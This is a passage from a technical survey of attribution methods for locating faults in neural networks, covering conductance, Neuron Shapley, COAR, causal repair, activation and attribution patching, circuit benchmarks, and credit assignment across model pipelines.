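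In semiconductor manufacturing, the cause itself may be unknown. *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* (Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues, 2025) studies a burst of defects in 572 silicon wafers, with 23,498 possible measurements per wafer, 94% of them missing. Ordinary Shapley calculations include impossible production routes, such as forming a pattern without etching it. The paper allows only sequences that start at the first step and skip nothing, which leaves a single order. A measurement's score is the change in the predicted probability of a defect when that measurement is added to all the earlier ones. The method estimates later measurements from wafers that shared production lots.

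The scores can be plotted as a running total, and Miyaguchi and colleagues interpret sudden jumps as potential root causes. They did not compare the jumps with a confirmed cause. Using one order also tends to give a higher score to the later of two bad steps that cause a defect together, even if the earlier one is easier to correct.

Automotive tests allow a direct check because engineers can choose where to put the fault. In *An explainable hybrid deep learning-enabled intelligent fault detection and diagnosis approach*, Abboush, Ghannoum and Rausch (2026) injected errors into known sensor and actuator signals during virtual test drives, with a real control unit connected to a simulated car. They trained a network to recognise the type and location of each fault, including simultaneous faults.

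Abboush and colleagues used the known locations to check the network's predictions. They compared integrated gradients and three related methods by how well each selected variables for a simpler model. This tests which signals help the network recognise a fault, and a healthy signal that reacts strongly to the fault could pass. The network itself locates the fault, which requires labelled examples of faults in each place. Fung and colleagues ruled out this approach for attacks on industrial plants because such examples are too scarce.

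## Attribution to neurons, filters and other components

The methods described so far score a model's inputs. To repair a network without retraining it, an engineer also needs to know which internal components to change, and an image network can have tens of thousands of filters. Researchers have adapted integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME's regression to score these components.

### Conductance

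Integrated gradients divides the change in output among the inputs. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) work out how much of that change passes through a given hidden unit, such as a neuron, and call this amount the unit's conductance. An input affects the output through unit y in two stages: the input changes y, and y changes the output. Conductance multiplies the slopes of the two stages at each point on the path from baseline to input, averages the products along the path, and adds up the results for all inputs:

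Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

Suppose a network calculates y = 2x and outputs the smaller of y and 1. As x rises from 0 to 1, the slope of y with respect to x is always 2. The slope of the output with respect to y is 1 until the output saturates at x = 0.5, and 0 after that. The product of the two slopes therefore averages 1, which equals the whole change in output. At x = 1, multiplying y's activation by its gradient would give 0.

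An earlier measure, internal influence, averages the slope of the network's output with respect to a neuron y but leaves out how y itself changes, so its score can have the wrong sign. For example, if y = −x and the network returns y, raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. The conductance of y is −1, which matches this change, but its internal influence is +1.

Conductance satisfies completeness separately in each layer, so the conductances of the units in any one hidden layer sum to the whole change in output. Scores from different layers therefore can't be added together as parts of one total. If a layer has only one unit and everything passes through it, that unit's conductance equals the whole change, whether or not the unit works properly.

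Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 photographs, using a network with 5,484 filters. They ablated the top-scoring filters one at a time and measured how well each filter's score correlated with the drop in output. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for the size of the activation. Gradient times activation did best, at 0.92, but Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that ablating one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient, which favours that score. When they ablated several filters together, removing an average of 3.7 filters with high conductance changed the network's prediction, whereas removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed it for only five of the 100 photographs.

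Simple scores do better in some tests. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) ranks attention heads and neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, then ablates or restores the top-ranked ones and measures the model's confidence. Ranking attention heads by activation size alone scored about 93, against 6 to 8 for a random ranking.

### Equal scores for different roles

Two components can have the same attribution score but compute different things. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that adds four numbers. One neuron adds the first two, another adds the last two, and the output is the sum of both neurons. For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), each neuron outputs 7 and, with a baseline of zero, receives an attribution of 7.

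Suppose the second number should have been 1, so the correct total was 11 instead of 14. Only the first neuron passes on the error, but the neurons' scores are equal. Geiger and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in integrated gradients. A single score can show how much a neuron contributes, but not which information it combines.

They propose testing a hypothesis about what each neuron does. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a second input, copies one neuron's activation into the first run, and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. If the second input is (3, 1, 5, 2), copying the first neuron's activation changes the output from 14 to 11, while copying the second neuron's activation leaves it at 14.

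Geiger and colleagues used this test on two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One, which was right 88% of the time, partly followed the steps of a logical procedure for the task, while the other, which was right 46% of the time, showed no sign of doing so. The test gives more information than a list of scores, but someone has to supply the procedure.

### Filters as players

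*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) treats a network's filters as the players and its accuracy as the payoff. Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images, which blocks the information it carries without shifting the average signal. They did not retrain the network afterwards.

The program samples random orders, as it would for features, and records how far accuracy drops as it removes each filter. Two shortcuts each reduce the computation about tenfold:

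- Once accuracy falls below a set threshold, the program stops removing filters and counts the contributions of the rest as zero.
- The program keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value, and continues sampling only those that might or might not belong in the top 100.

Removing the ten filters with the highest Neuron Shapley values lowered the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Removing about 30 of the top filters reduced accuracy to chance, but it took twice as many when filters were ranked by conductance. This comparison favours Neuron Shapley because its values are also calculated by removing filters and measuring accuracy.

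The top filters are the ones the network depends on most, so they are poor candidates for repair. To look for harmful filters, Ghorbani and Zou changed the payoff to a gender classifier's accuracy on face photographs balanced by gender and skin colour. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. Even removing 105 filters chosen using conductance raised overall accuracy to only 88.7%.

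Unlike the input attributions, these values depend on the right answers, because they are calculated from accuracy. The right answers specify what the whole network should output, but nobody has specified what each filter should output. A negative value therefore means that the network does better on these photographs without the filter, but it doesn't show that the filter malfunctions.

Another experiment examined an attack that fools Inception-v3 with tiny changes to a photograph. Removing 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 74% to 67%. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the change could design a new attack on the modified network, so removing the filters stopped this attack without making the network secure.

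Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, scored neurons using the increase in a network's error under slight noise as the payoff. They then searched for inputs that strongly activate the high-scoring neurons. This is a way to find inputs that make a model fail, rather than the part to repair.

### Predicting the effect of ablation

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced COAR (component attribution via regression). For one image and a ResNet-50 network with 22,720 filters, it works as follows:

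1. Ablate a random 5% of the filters by setting their weights to zero.
2. Run the network and record the margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A positive margin means that the prediction is correct.
3. Repeat this with new random sets of filters, 100,000 times in all.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the margin from which filters were left intact. Its coefficients are the attributions.

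This is much like using LIME on an image, with filters in place of patches and equal weight for every sample.

Shah and colleagues tested the attributions by ablating new random sets of filters and comparing the predicted margins with the actual ones. The average correlation was 0.65 for COAR. The next best method, which ablates each filter alone and adds up the effects, reached 0.34. Conductance and internal influence, both adapted from integrated gradients, had low correlations on all three networks in the study.

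The test measures exactly what COAR's regression learns to predict, whereas conductance describes how the output of an intact network changes between a baseline image and the actual one. Conductance's low correlation means that it predicts the effects of large ablations poorly, but it may still describe the change in the intact network correctly. COAR's own correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

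Like LIME with a narrow kernel, COAR can miss redundancy. If the margin is 1 when either of two filters is present and 0 when both are missing, and each filter is missing 5% of the time, COAR gives each a score of about 0.05, whereas each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

Real networks contain backups of this kind. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies attention heads that take over when researchers ablate the heads that normally perform a task. It looks for heads whose ablation matters much more once the main heads are gone. This method scored 0.941 at identifying the backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. The user has to know the main heads already, and the result comes from one model and one task.

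A method that gives each component a single score also misses other interactions. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) argues for adding terms for groups of components. Even scores for every pair are not enough, because strong pairwise links among three components could come from one effect involving all three or from three unrelated effects.

### Repairs guided by COAR

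Shah and colleagues also used COAR to repair a network by choosing which filters to ablate. Their procedure, COAR-EDIT, calculates attributions for a few images that the network should handle differently and for some reference images. It uses a t-test to compare each filter's average attribution in the two groups, then ablates the filters that lower the margin most on the target images relative to the reference images.

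| Problem | Filters ablated | Accuracy on the target images | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 25 of 2,306 | 37% to 84% | Change of at most 1 point on images without the trigger |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 210 of 22,720 | 64% to 83% | No loss of average accuracy |
| CelebA, worst group | 26 of 22,720 | 47% to 85% | 5% drop in overall accuracy |

A backdoor is a hidden pattern, or trigger, that makes a network give an answer an attacker chose. The researchers added a blue square to half of the "airplane" pictures in the training set. Adding the square to test images then lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. Waterbirds and CelebA are photo datasets on which networks do badly for groups that are rare in the training data.

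The backdoor experiment gives the best evidence about diagnosis, because the researchers had planted the problem themselves. COAR-EDIT found the 25 filters using only ten pairs of images, with and without the square. Ablating these filters raised the correlation between the network's outputs for the two versions of an image from 0.41 to 0.92, so the filters carried much of the trigger's effect. But the backdoor came from the training data, and a new network trained on the same pictures would probably learn it again.

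COAR-EDIT finds filters that control a prediction, whether or not the prediction is wrong. Shah and colleagues used it to cut ResNet-50's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% by ablating eight filters, without affecting other classes. They could also correct any single mistake on ImageNet's validation images, with a median loss of at most 0.2% in overall accuracy. In one case, ablating three filters changed "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen". Such an edit is a repair only if the label is right, because with a wrong label it would replace a correct prediction with an incorrect one.

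### Why a successful repair does not prove origin

In the first section's example, disabling module B stopped the false alarm even though B was healthy. This can happen in many more ways in a network, because changing one component can compensate for a problem in another.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how much a successful edit proves. They began with a published method for making a language model more truthful. The method selects the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, then shifts those activations toward true answers. Shifting these heads worked much better than shifting 16 random heads, which suggested that the model represented truth in the selected heads.

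Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed shift with the best edit they could find by training. Editing the selected heads now worked about as well as training all the heads, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also tried editing 24 random heads one at a time, and editing any one of five of them was enough on its own. None of those five had activations that distinguished true answers well. The selected heads had done better earlier because the edit was crude, not because they had a special role in producing truthful answers.

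This result counts more against repairs that retrain weights than against those that only ablate components, because training can teach a component to do something new, while ablation can only remove what it already does. For example, Ghorbani and Zou's random removals had no effect on accuracy. Even so, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that a repair at one location does not show that editing that component was necessary, that it was the best option, or that components with higher scores are easier to edit successfully.

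### Causality-based repair

One way to test a method for locating faults is to repair the components it selects and compare the result with repairs elsewhere. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, did this for CARE, which is unrelated to the customer-service system of the same name. CARE fixes a neuron at a chosen value, runs the network on many inputs and measures the average amount of bad behaviour:

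score(x) = E[bad behaviour | do(x = β)]

The "do" means that the program sets neuron x to the value β regardless of the input. For a backdoor, the bad behaviour is the network's score for the attacker's chosen class. For unfairness, it is the difference in the prediction when only a protected characteristic, such as gender, changes. CARE selects the highest-scoring neurons, up to 10% of the total, and searches for new weights that reduce the bad behaviour while preserving accuracy.

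Geiger and colleagues explain that a gradient measures the causal effect of a very small change, although the CARE paper contrasts its method with gradients and describes them as measuring correlation. CARE differs from gradients mainly in making larger changes and in measuring the bad behaviour directly.

To test the selection, they ran the same search on other neurons. The table gives averages over six fairness repairs, three backdoored image networks and three networks for avoiding aircraft collisions:

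| Neurons adjusted | Unfairness removed | Accuracy lost in fairness repairs | Backdoor success removed | Safety violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest causal scores | 62% | 1.5 points | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Highest gradients | 74% | 17.8 points | 27% | 36% |
| Random | 74% | 11.8 points | 6% | 24% |
| All | 68% | 20.1 points | 36% | 74% |

Adjusting random neurons removed more unfairness than adjusting the ones CARE selected, but it also lowered accuracy much more. A network that gives everyone the same prediction is perfectly fair by this measure, so adjusting many different neurons can reduce unfairness by making the network less useful. The choice of neurons mattered far more for backdoors. The results for adjusting all the neurons are harder to interpret because the search ran out of time before it converged.

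*Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, a 2025 review, divides later work into methods that intervene on input features and methods that intervene on neurons. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SHARPEN, a recent example of the second kind. To repair a backdoor, SHARPEN estimates Shapley values for the activations in the attacked network and in a clean copy from before the attack, using the same triggered image for both. It then adjusts the neurons and filters whose values differ most between the two networks.

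On one backdoored network, adjusting the top-ranked components cut the attack's success by 99%, compared with 0.5% for random components and 0.05% for the lowest-ranked ones. In a model of people's incomes, the same three choices cut racial bias by 91%, 36% and 17%, so which components were adjusted again mattered less for fairness than for backdoors. On a larger network, VGG16, SHARPEN cut the success of three attacks by 87% to 99.8%, while CARE cut it by less than 2%. One of SHARPEN's repairs to VGG16 also lowered the network's accuracy by 11%.

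The clean copy gives SHARPEN a standard of correct behaviour for every neuron, which is what made it possible to identify module A in the false alarm. But someone who has a clean copy could use it instead of repairing the attacked one, and finding the fault without a clean copy is harder.

### Neurons to blame and neurons to change

Some methods for repairing language models assume that the neurons with high attribution are the ones to fix. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025) introduced one such method, STAR, for models that write code, and calls these "buggy neurons".

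In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on code models with outdated knowledge. For example, when a new version of a software library removes an option from a function, a model trained on the old version keeps using that option and its code fails. For each failure, the researchers calculated a patch that could change any neuron in the layers they had selected, and ranked the neurons by their share of the patch. They compared the top of this ranking with an equally long list of the neurons that contributed most to the wrong output.

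On average, only 15% to 20% of the neurons on the two lists combined appeared on both, and the overlap did not exceed 29% in any of 1,332 cases. Two unrelated lists would overlap by about 2%, so attribution was informative but far from sufficient. Gu and colleagues caution that their patch is not the only correct one, because a repair can be made in many different sets of neurons.

Their own method, ASTRA, still uses attribution to choose neurons, but looks for those that need only a small change. It then calculates a single patch for all the wrong words and symbols in an answer. On average, the repaired models solved 66.7% of the programming tasks, compared with 48.4% for STAR and 20.1% without repair. The patches mostly added something new to a neuron's output, rather than strengthening or weakening what was already there. This makes sense, because the library had changed after the models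 learned it, so the neurons had not malfunctioned.

Changing a component with a high attribution may also have little effect. *reward-lens* (2026) examines reward models, which score the answers of other language models. It compares each component's direct contribution to the final score with the result of activation patching, which replaces the component's activation with its value from another run. Components in the late layers had the largest attributions, but patching them had almost no effect. The components with the largest patching effects were in the early layers and had unremarkable attributions.

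## Gradient estimates of causal effects in language models

Activation patching, which contradicted the reward models' attribution scores in the previous section, measures a component's effect by intervening on it. Testing every component of a large language model this way is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead.

### Patching one activation

A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses two prompts that differ in one name:

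- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" (the answer is "Mary")
- Corrupted: the same sentence, except that Mary gave the bag (the answer is "John")

The output to explain is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Activation patching then has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
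3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with its saved clean value and let the later layers recalculate.
4. Take the change in the logit difference as the effect of that activation.

Suppose the difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If patching one attention head raises it from −3 to −1, the head's effect is 2, a third of the total change of 6.

The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can detect. Both sentences need a name at the end, so the parts of the model that recognise the need for a name behave the same way in both runs and receive no score. By patching GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, Nanda instead traced the information about who gave the bag. This information was at the position of the giver's name in the early layers and moved to the end of the sentence around layers 7 and 8.

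The interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues are the same operation as activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list "causal tracing" and "resample ablation" as other names for it.

### The first-order estimate

Attribution patching replaces the intervention with a straight-line approximation. Let a be an activation in the corrupted run, a + δ its value in the clean run, and M the logit difference as a function of that activation. Then:

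M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

Activation patching measures the left side. The right side is the gradient in the corrupted run multiplied by the change in the activation. This is the old method of multiplying a gradient by a feature's distance from its baseline, with an internal activation as the feature and the other prompt as the baseline.

Attribution patching is faster than patching each activation separately because one backward pass gives the gradients for all activations at once. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position in a prompt of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching takes one run on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two more runs. Nanda therefore estimates that it is about 30,000 times faster.

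Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and poor for the residual stream, the running total to which every head and layer adds its output. He recommends using it to generate hypotheses and then checking the highest-scoring activations with real patches. This check catches components that wrongly score high but misses those that wrongly score low, because they are never patched. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two kinds of failure that cause these wrongly low scores and proposes a modified estimate to reduce them.

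### Averaging gradients between the prompts

Researchers also score the connections, or edges, through which components pass information to each other. They do this to find a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour on one task. Syed, Rager and Conmy's *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* uses edge attribution patching (EAP) to score all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small with two forward passes and one backward pass.

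EAP uses the gradient at one prompt, so saturation can make its estimates wrong. In the earlier example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), let the activation x be 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the corrupted value into the clean run lowers the output by 1, but EAP estimates no effect. With the gradient on the corrupted prompt, the estimate would be a drop of 2.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over blends of the two prompts. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is:

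(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) × Σₖ ∂L/∂zᵥ (e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1 to m

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and e and e′ are the numerical representations of those prompts' words. L is the output measure with its sign reversed, and ∂L/∂zᵥ is the gradient of L with respect to v's input. Hanna and colleagues use five steps. If x rises steadily from 0 to 2 as the prompts blend, five steps give an estimated drop of 0.8, and more steps bring the estimate closer to 1.

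However, adding steps does not always make the estimate converge to the patching effect, because blending the prompts changes every component at once, while a patch changes only one. Suppose the output is x₁ × x₂, and the two activations are 2 and 3 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one. Patching either activation to 0 lowers the output by 6, but averaging the gradients along the blend gives an estimated drop of only 3 for each.

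Hanna and colleagues judged circuits by faithfulness. They ran the model on clean prompts, replaced everything that passed along edges outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run, and measured how much of the original behaviour remained. On six tasks with GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, although circuits based on real patches were sometimes more faithful than both. A circuit could also share most of its components with a known one and still be unfaithful, so overlap alone is weak evidence that a method works.

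### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, work out what the straight-line estimate leaves out:

true effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of M, so the middle term measures how the output curves in the direction of the patch. If M = a² and a changes from 1 to 3, the true effect is 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is 2, so the middle term adds the remaining ½ × 2 × 2² = 4.

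Earlier corrections estimated this curvature from the patched component, for example from a neuron's activation function. But a patch also changes what the later layers compute. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of this downstream computation was 2 to 66 times the component's local curvature, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting neurons' scores with the local curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

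LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations throughout the network, was one suspected source of error in attribution patching. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed it from GPT-2 models by fine-tuning them. Contrary to expectations in the field, attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate, which suggests that most of its error comes from elsewhere.

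The middle term, ½ δᵀHδ, also helps identify unreliable estimates. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of this term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. A score near 1 means the omitted term is about as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

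To correct an estimate, a program adds the middle term, which takes one more backward pass. If the activation changes too much for a single step, the program can divide the change into K steps and correct each one, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error in proportion to 1/K². The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

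| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction worked well for the name task on GPT-2 and Llama, but on Pythia a single step overshot and doubled the error. The factual prompts, which Zhang and Wang corrupted by inserting a random token, are a bigger problem for their account, because most of the error remained after the correction. The second-order term therefore can't have been the main source of error on those prompts. Integrated gradients, applied to each head separately, did about as well as the five-step correction on the smaller models, but would take about 25 GPU-days per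 task on the models with at least 8 billion parameters.

The error also depended on the type of component. Across the models tested, the median was 4% to 7% for attention heads but 42% to 45% for the residual stream, which fits Nanda's experience.

A large estimation error can make a diagnosis miss an important attention head. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 (L4H11) had a true effect of 0.765 on the name task, the 7th largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so an engineer who checked only the top 20 with real patches would have missed it. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 would have correctly triggered the warning.

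### Calibrating with a few exact measurements

Patching a component shows how wrong its estimated effect was, and other components may have similar errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) uses this in a method called Guided-AP. The method patches a small, representative sample of components and adds the median error to every estimate it has not checked. If the sampled errors were 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30, it would add 0.03 to the rest. It uses the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

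With 256 exact measurements per layer, Guided-AP lowered the average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same time to check only the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. A shift based on the median error of the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the calibration mainly improved the sizes of the scores rather than the identification of the most important neurons.

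Guided-AP can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts. On factual prompts, this cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% for attention heads in two models. On the name task with Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because only components with large estimates were measured on each earlier prompt, and their errors were not typical.

Exact measurements are necessary in some models because the gradient estimate can fail altogether. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They corrupted the instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right", and patched the output of whole attention layers. The estimates correlated strongly with the patching effects in GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.946), but showed no significant correlation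 in π0.5 (r = 0.089, p = 0.49).

Instructions involving a change of direction caused some of the worst estimation errors in π0.5. In several layers, the estimate was close to zero even though the patch had a strong negative effect. Leaving out these instructions barely changed the correlation, which was 0.097. The size of the patches cannot be the whole explanation either, since patches at the same place worked well in GR00T. Anyone using attribution patching on a new model therefore needs to compare some of the scores with real patches before relying on the rest.

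### Benchmarks for circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing methods of finding circuits. Its tasks include the name task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that no method can rank first just because it was tested at a size that suits it. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit produces the same logit difference as the whole model.

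The benchmark turns these measurements into two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve and rewards finding parts that help with the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it also rewards finding parts that make performance worse. CMD is more relevant to explaining a failure, because the harmful parts may be the ones we are looking for.

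Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep performed best. Zhang and Wang later ran their correction on the benchmark. Here are two of their six settings, where higher is better for CPR and lower is better for CMD:

| Method | GPT-2, names: CPR | GPT-2, names: CMD | Gemma-2-2B, names: CPR | Gemma-2-2B, names: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.19 | 0.035 | 1.28 | 0.045 |
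| EAP-IG | 1.83 | 0.032 | 3.29 | 0.054 |
| Five-step correction | 2.24 | 0.025 | 2.15 | 0.054 |

The five-step correction beat both other methods on both scores in five of the six settings. The exception was Gemma on the name task, where EAP-IG had the best CPR and plain EAP had the best CMD. Better estimates for individual edges therefore usually improve a circuit, but not always, because edges can have different effects together than alone.

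### Whether the same circuit appears twice

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on MIB. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts for the same task was about half the mean even with exact patching, and often exceeded the mean with EAP.

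An edge can matter for one sentence and not for another, so the variation under exact patching is not necessarily an error. Someone investigating a single failure can measure the effect on that prompt. But a circuit meant to describe a whole task depends on which prompts the researcher used. When Méloux and colleagues drew new samples from the same set of prompts and repeated the search, pairs of the resulting circuits shared on average 56% of the edges that appeared in either. They tentatively suggest 80% as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

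Changing the settings could matter even more. On a task about the order of years, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that shared only three edges (an overlap of 8.6%). Yet the circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. More than one circuit may therefore reproduce a model's behaviour, so an edge's absence from one of them is weak evidence that the edge is irrelevant.

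Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for six tasks in five models, with whole attention heads and blocks of neurons as the components. The circuits were consistent within a task, and in the median case, 88.6% of the components in a single example's circuit recurred in at least half of the task's examples. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuit for a different task.

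Ablating circuits made of individual neurons mostly damaged the intended task, but the neurons that recurred across examples covered only 3.9% of a single example's circuit. Disabling a component-level circuit to stop one bad behaviour would probably damage others, and a neuron-level circuit found on a few examples might miss the next failure.

The choice of method also made a large difference. For the same task, EAP-IG and relevance patching produced component-level circuits with an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

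### What an exact patch leaves open

Even without estimation error, researchers would still have to choose a contrasting prompt. Mueller and colleagues point out that replacing a name with a random one changes the name task into choosing the right name over a random one. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus on how to corrupt prompts or measure the effects. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, avoid using a contrasting prompt by looking for gradient patterns that persist across paraphrases of the same prompt. On twelve tasks in two small models, their method matched or beat the EAP family.

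The natural contrast for diagnosing a failure is a similar prompt that the model answers correctly. Patching in a component's value from that prompt resembles the correction test from the first section, but nobody has established that the component should have produced that value on the failing prompt.

When a model has backup components, the result of patching can depend on its direction. Suppose either of two heads can supply the right name. Copying one head's clean activation into the corrupted run restores the answer, so both heads receive high scores. Corrupting one head in the clean run changes nothing, because the other still works. If both heads are necessary, restoring only one doesn't restore the answer, and corrupting either breaks it. Patching in both directions distinguishes these cases. Later layers can also compensate for a change. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest this as one possible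 reason why some late layers in their robot models had negative scores.

Patching can also create states that never occur in normal use. Each patched value comes from a real run, so it is more realistic than zeros or random noise, but its combination with the network's other activations may not be realistic. For example, a patched head can carry the information that John gave the bag while the rest of the network is processing a sentence in which Mary gave it.

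The problem can grow when researchers train a method to choose which part of an activation to copy. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports a case with film reviews in which copying one learned part of a model's final state moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state. The paper proves that, to first order, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole moves the answer by 1 and one part moves it by 3, the rest must move it by −2. Most of the excess disappeared when the method was trained to match the effect of the whole input instead of being rewarded for larger effects.

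Tanyel and Ayvaz also cite a dispute about a similar case, which Makelov and colleagues attributed to a normally dormant pathway in the network. Wu and colleagues disagreed. If patches can activate such pathways, a patch could correct a wrong answer through a part of the network that had no role in producing the error.

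## Locating a faulty module in a pipeline

Many AI systems chain several models, called modules, so that the output of one becomes the input to the next. Modules are easier to test than the parts of a neural network, because a person can often read a module's output and say what it should have been. But errors spread along the chain, so a module that works correctly can still give a wrong answer because an earlier one gave it a wrong input.

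*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that writes captions for photographs. A detector lists words that seem to fit the picture, a language model turns them into 500 candidate captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker chooses one. For one photograph, the detector listed a kite and missed an umbrella, so even a perfect language model could not have described the scene from that list.

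Several modules can also contribute to one error. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the image. The detector had given "blender" a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence anyway. Correcting one module's output can even make the final output worse. In a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When people corrected the list, the language model treated a bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead.

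### Passing credit back through a chain

DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values for the original features of a whole chain. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, extended it to chains that mix neural networks, decision trees and linear models. It starts with the last model and divides the change in its output, relative to a baseline, among its inputs. If one of those inputs is the output h of an earlier model, DeepSHAP divides h's share among that model's features:

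share of xᵢ = (contribution of xᵢ to h) × (share of h) / (change in h)

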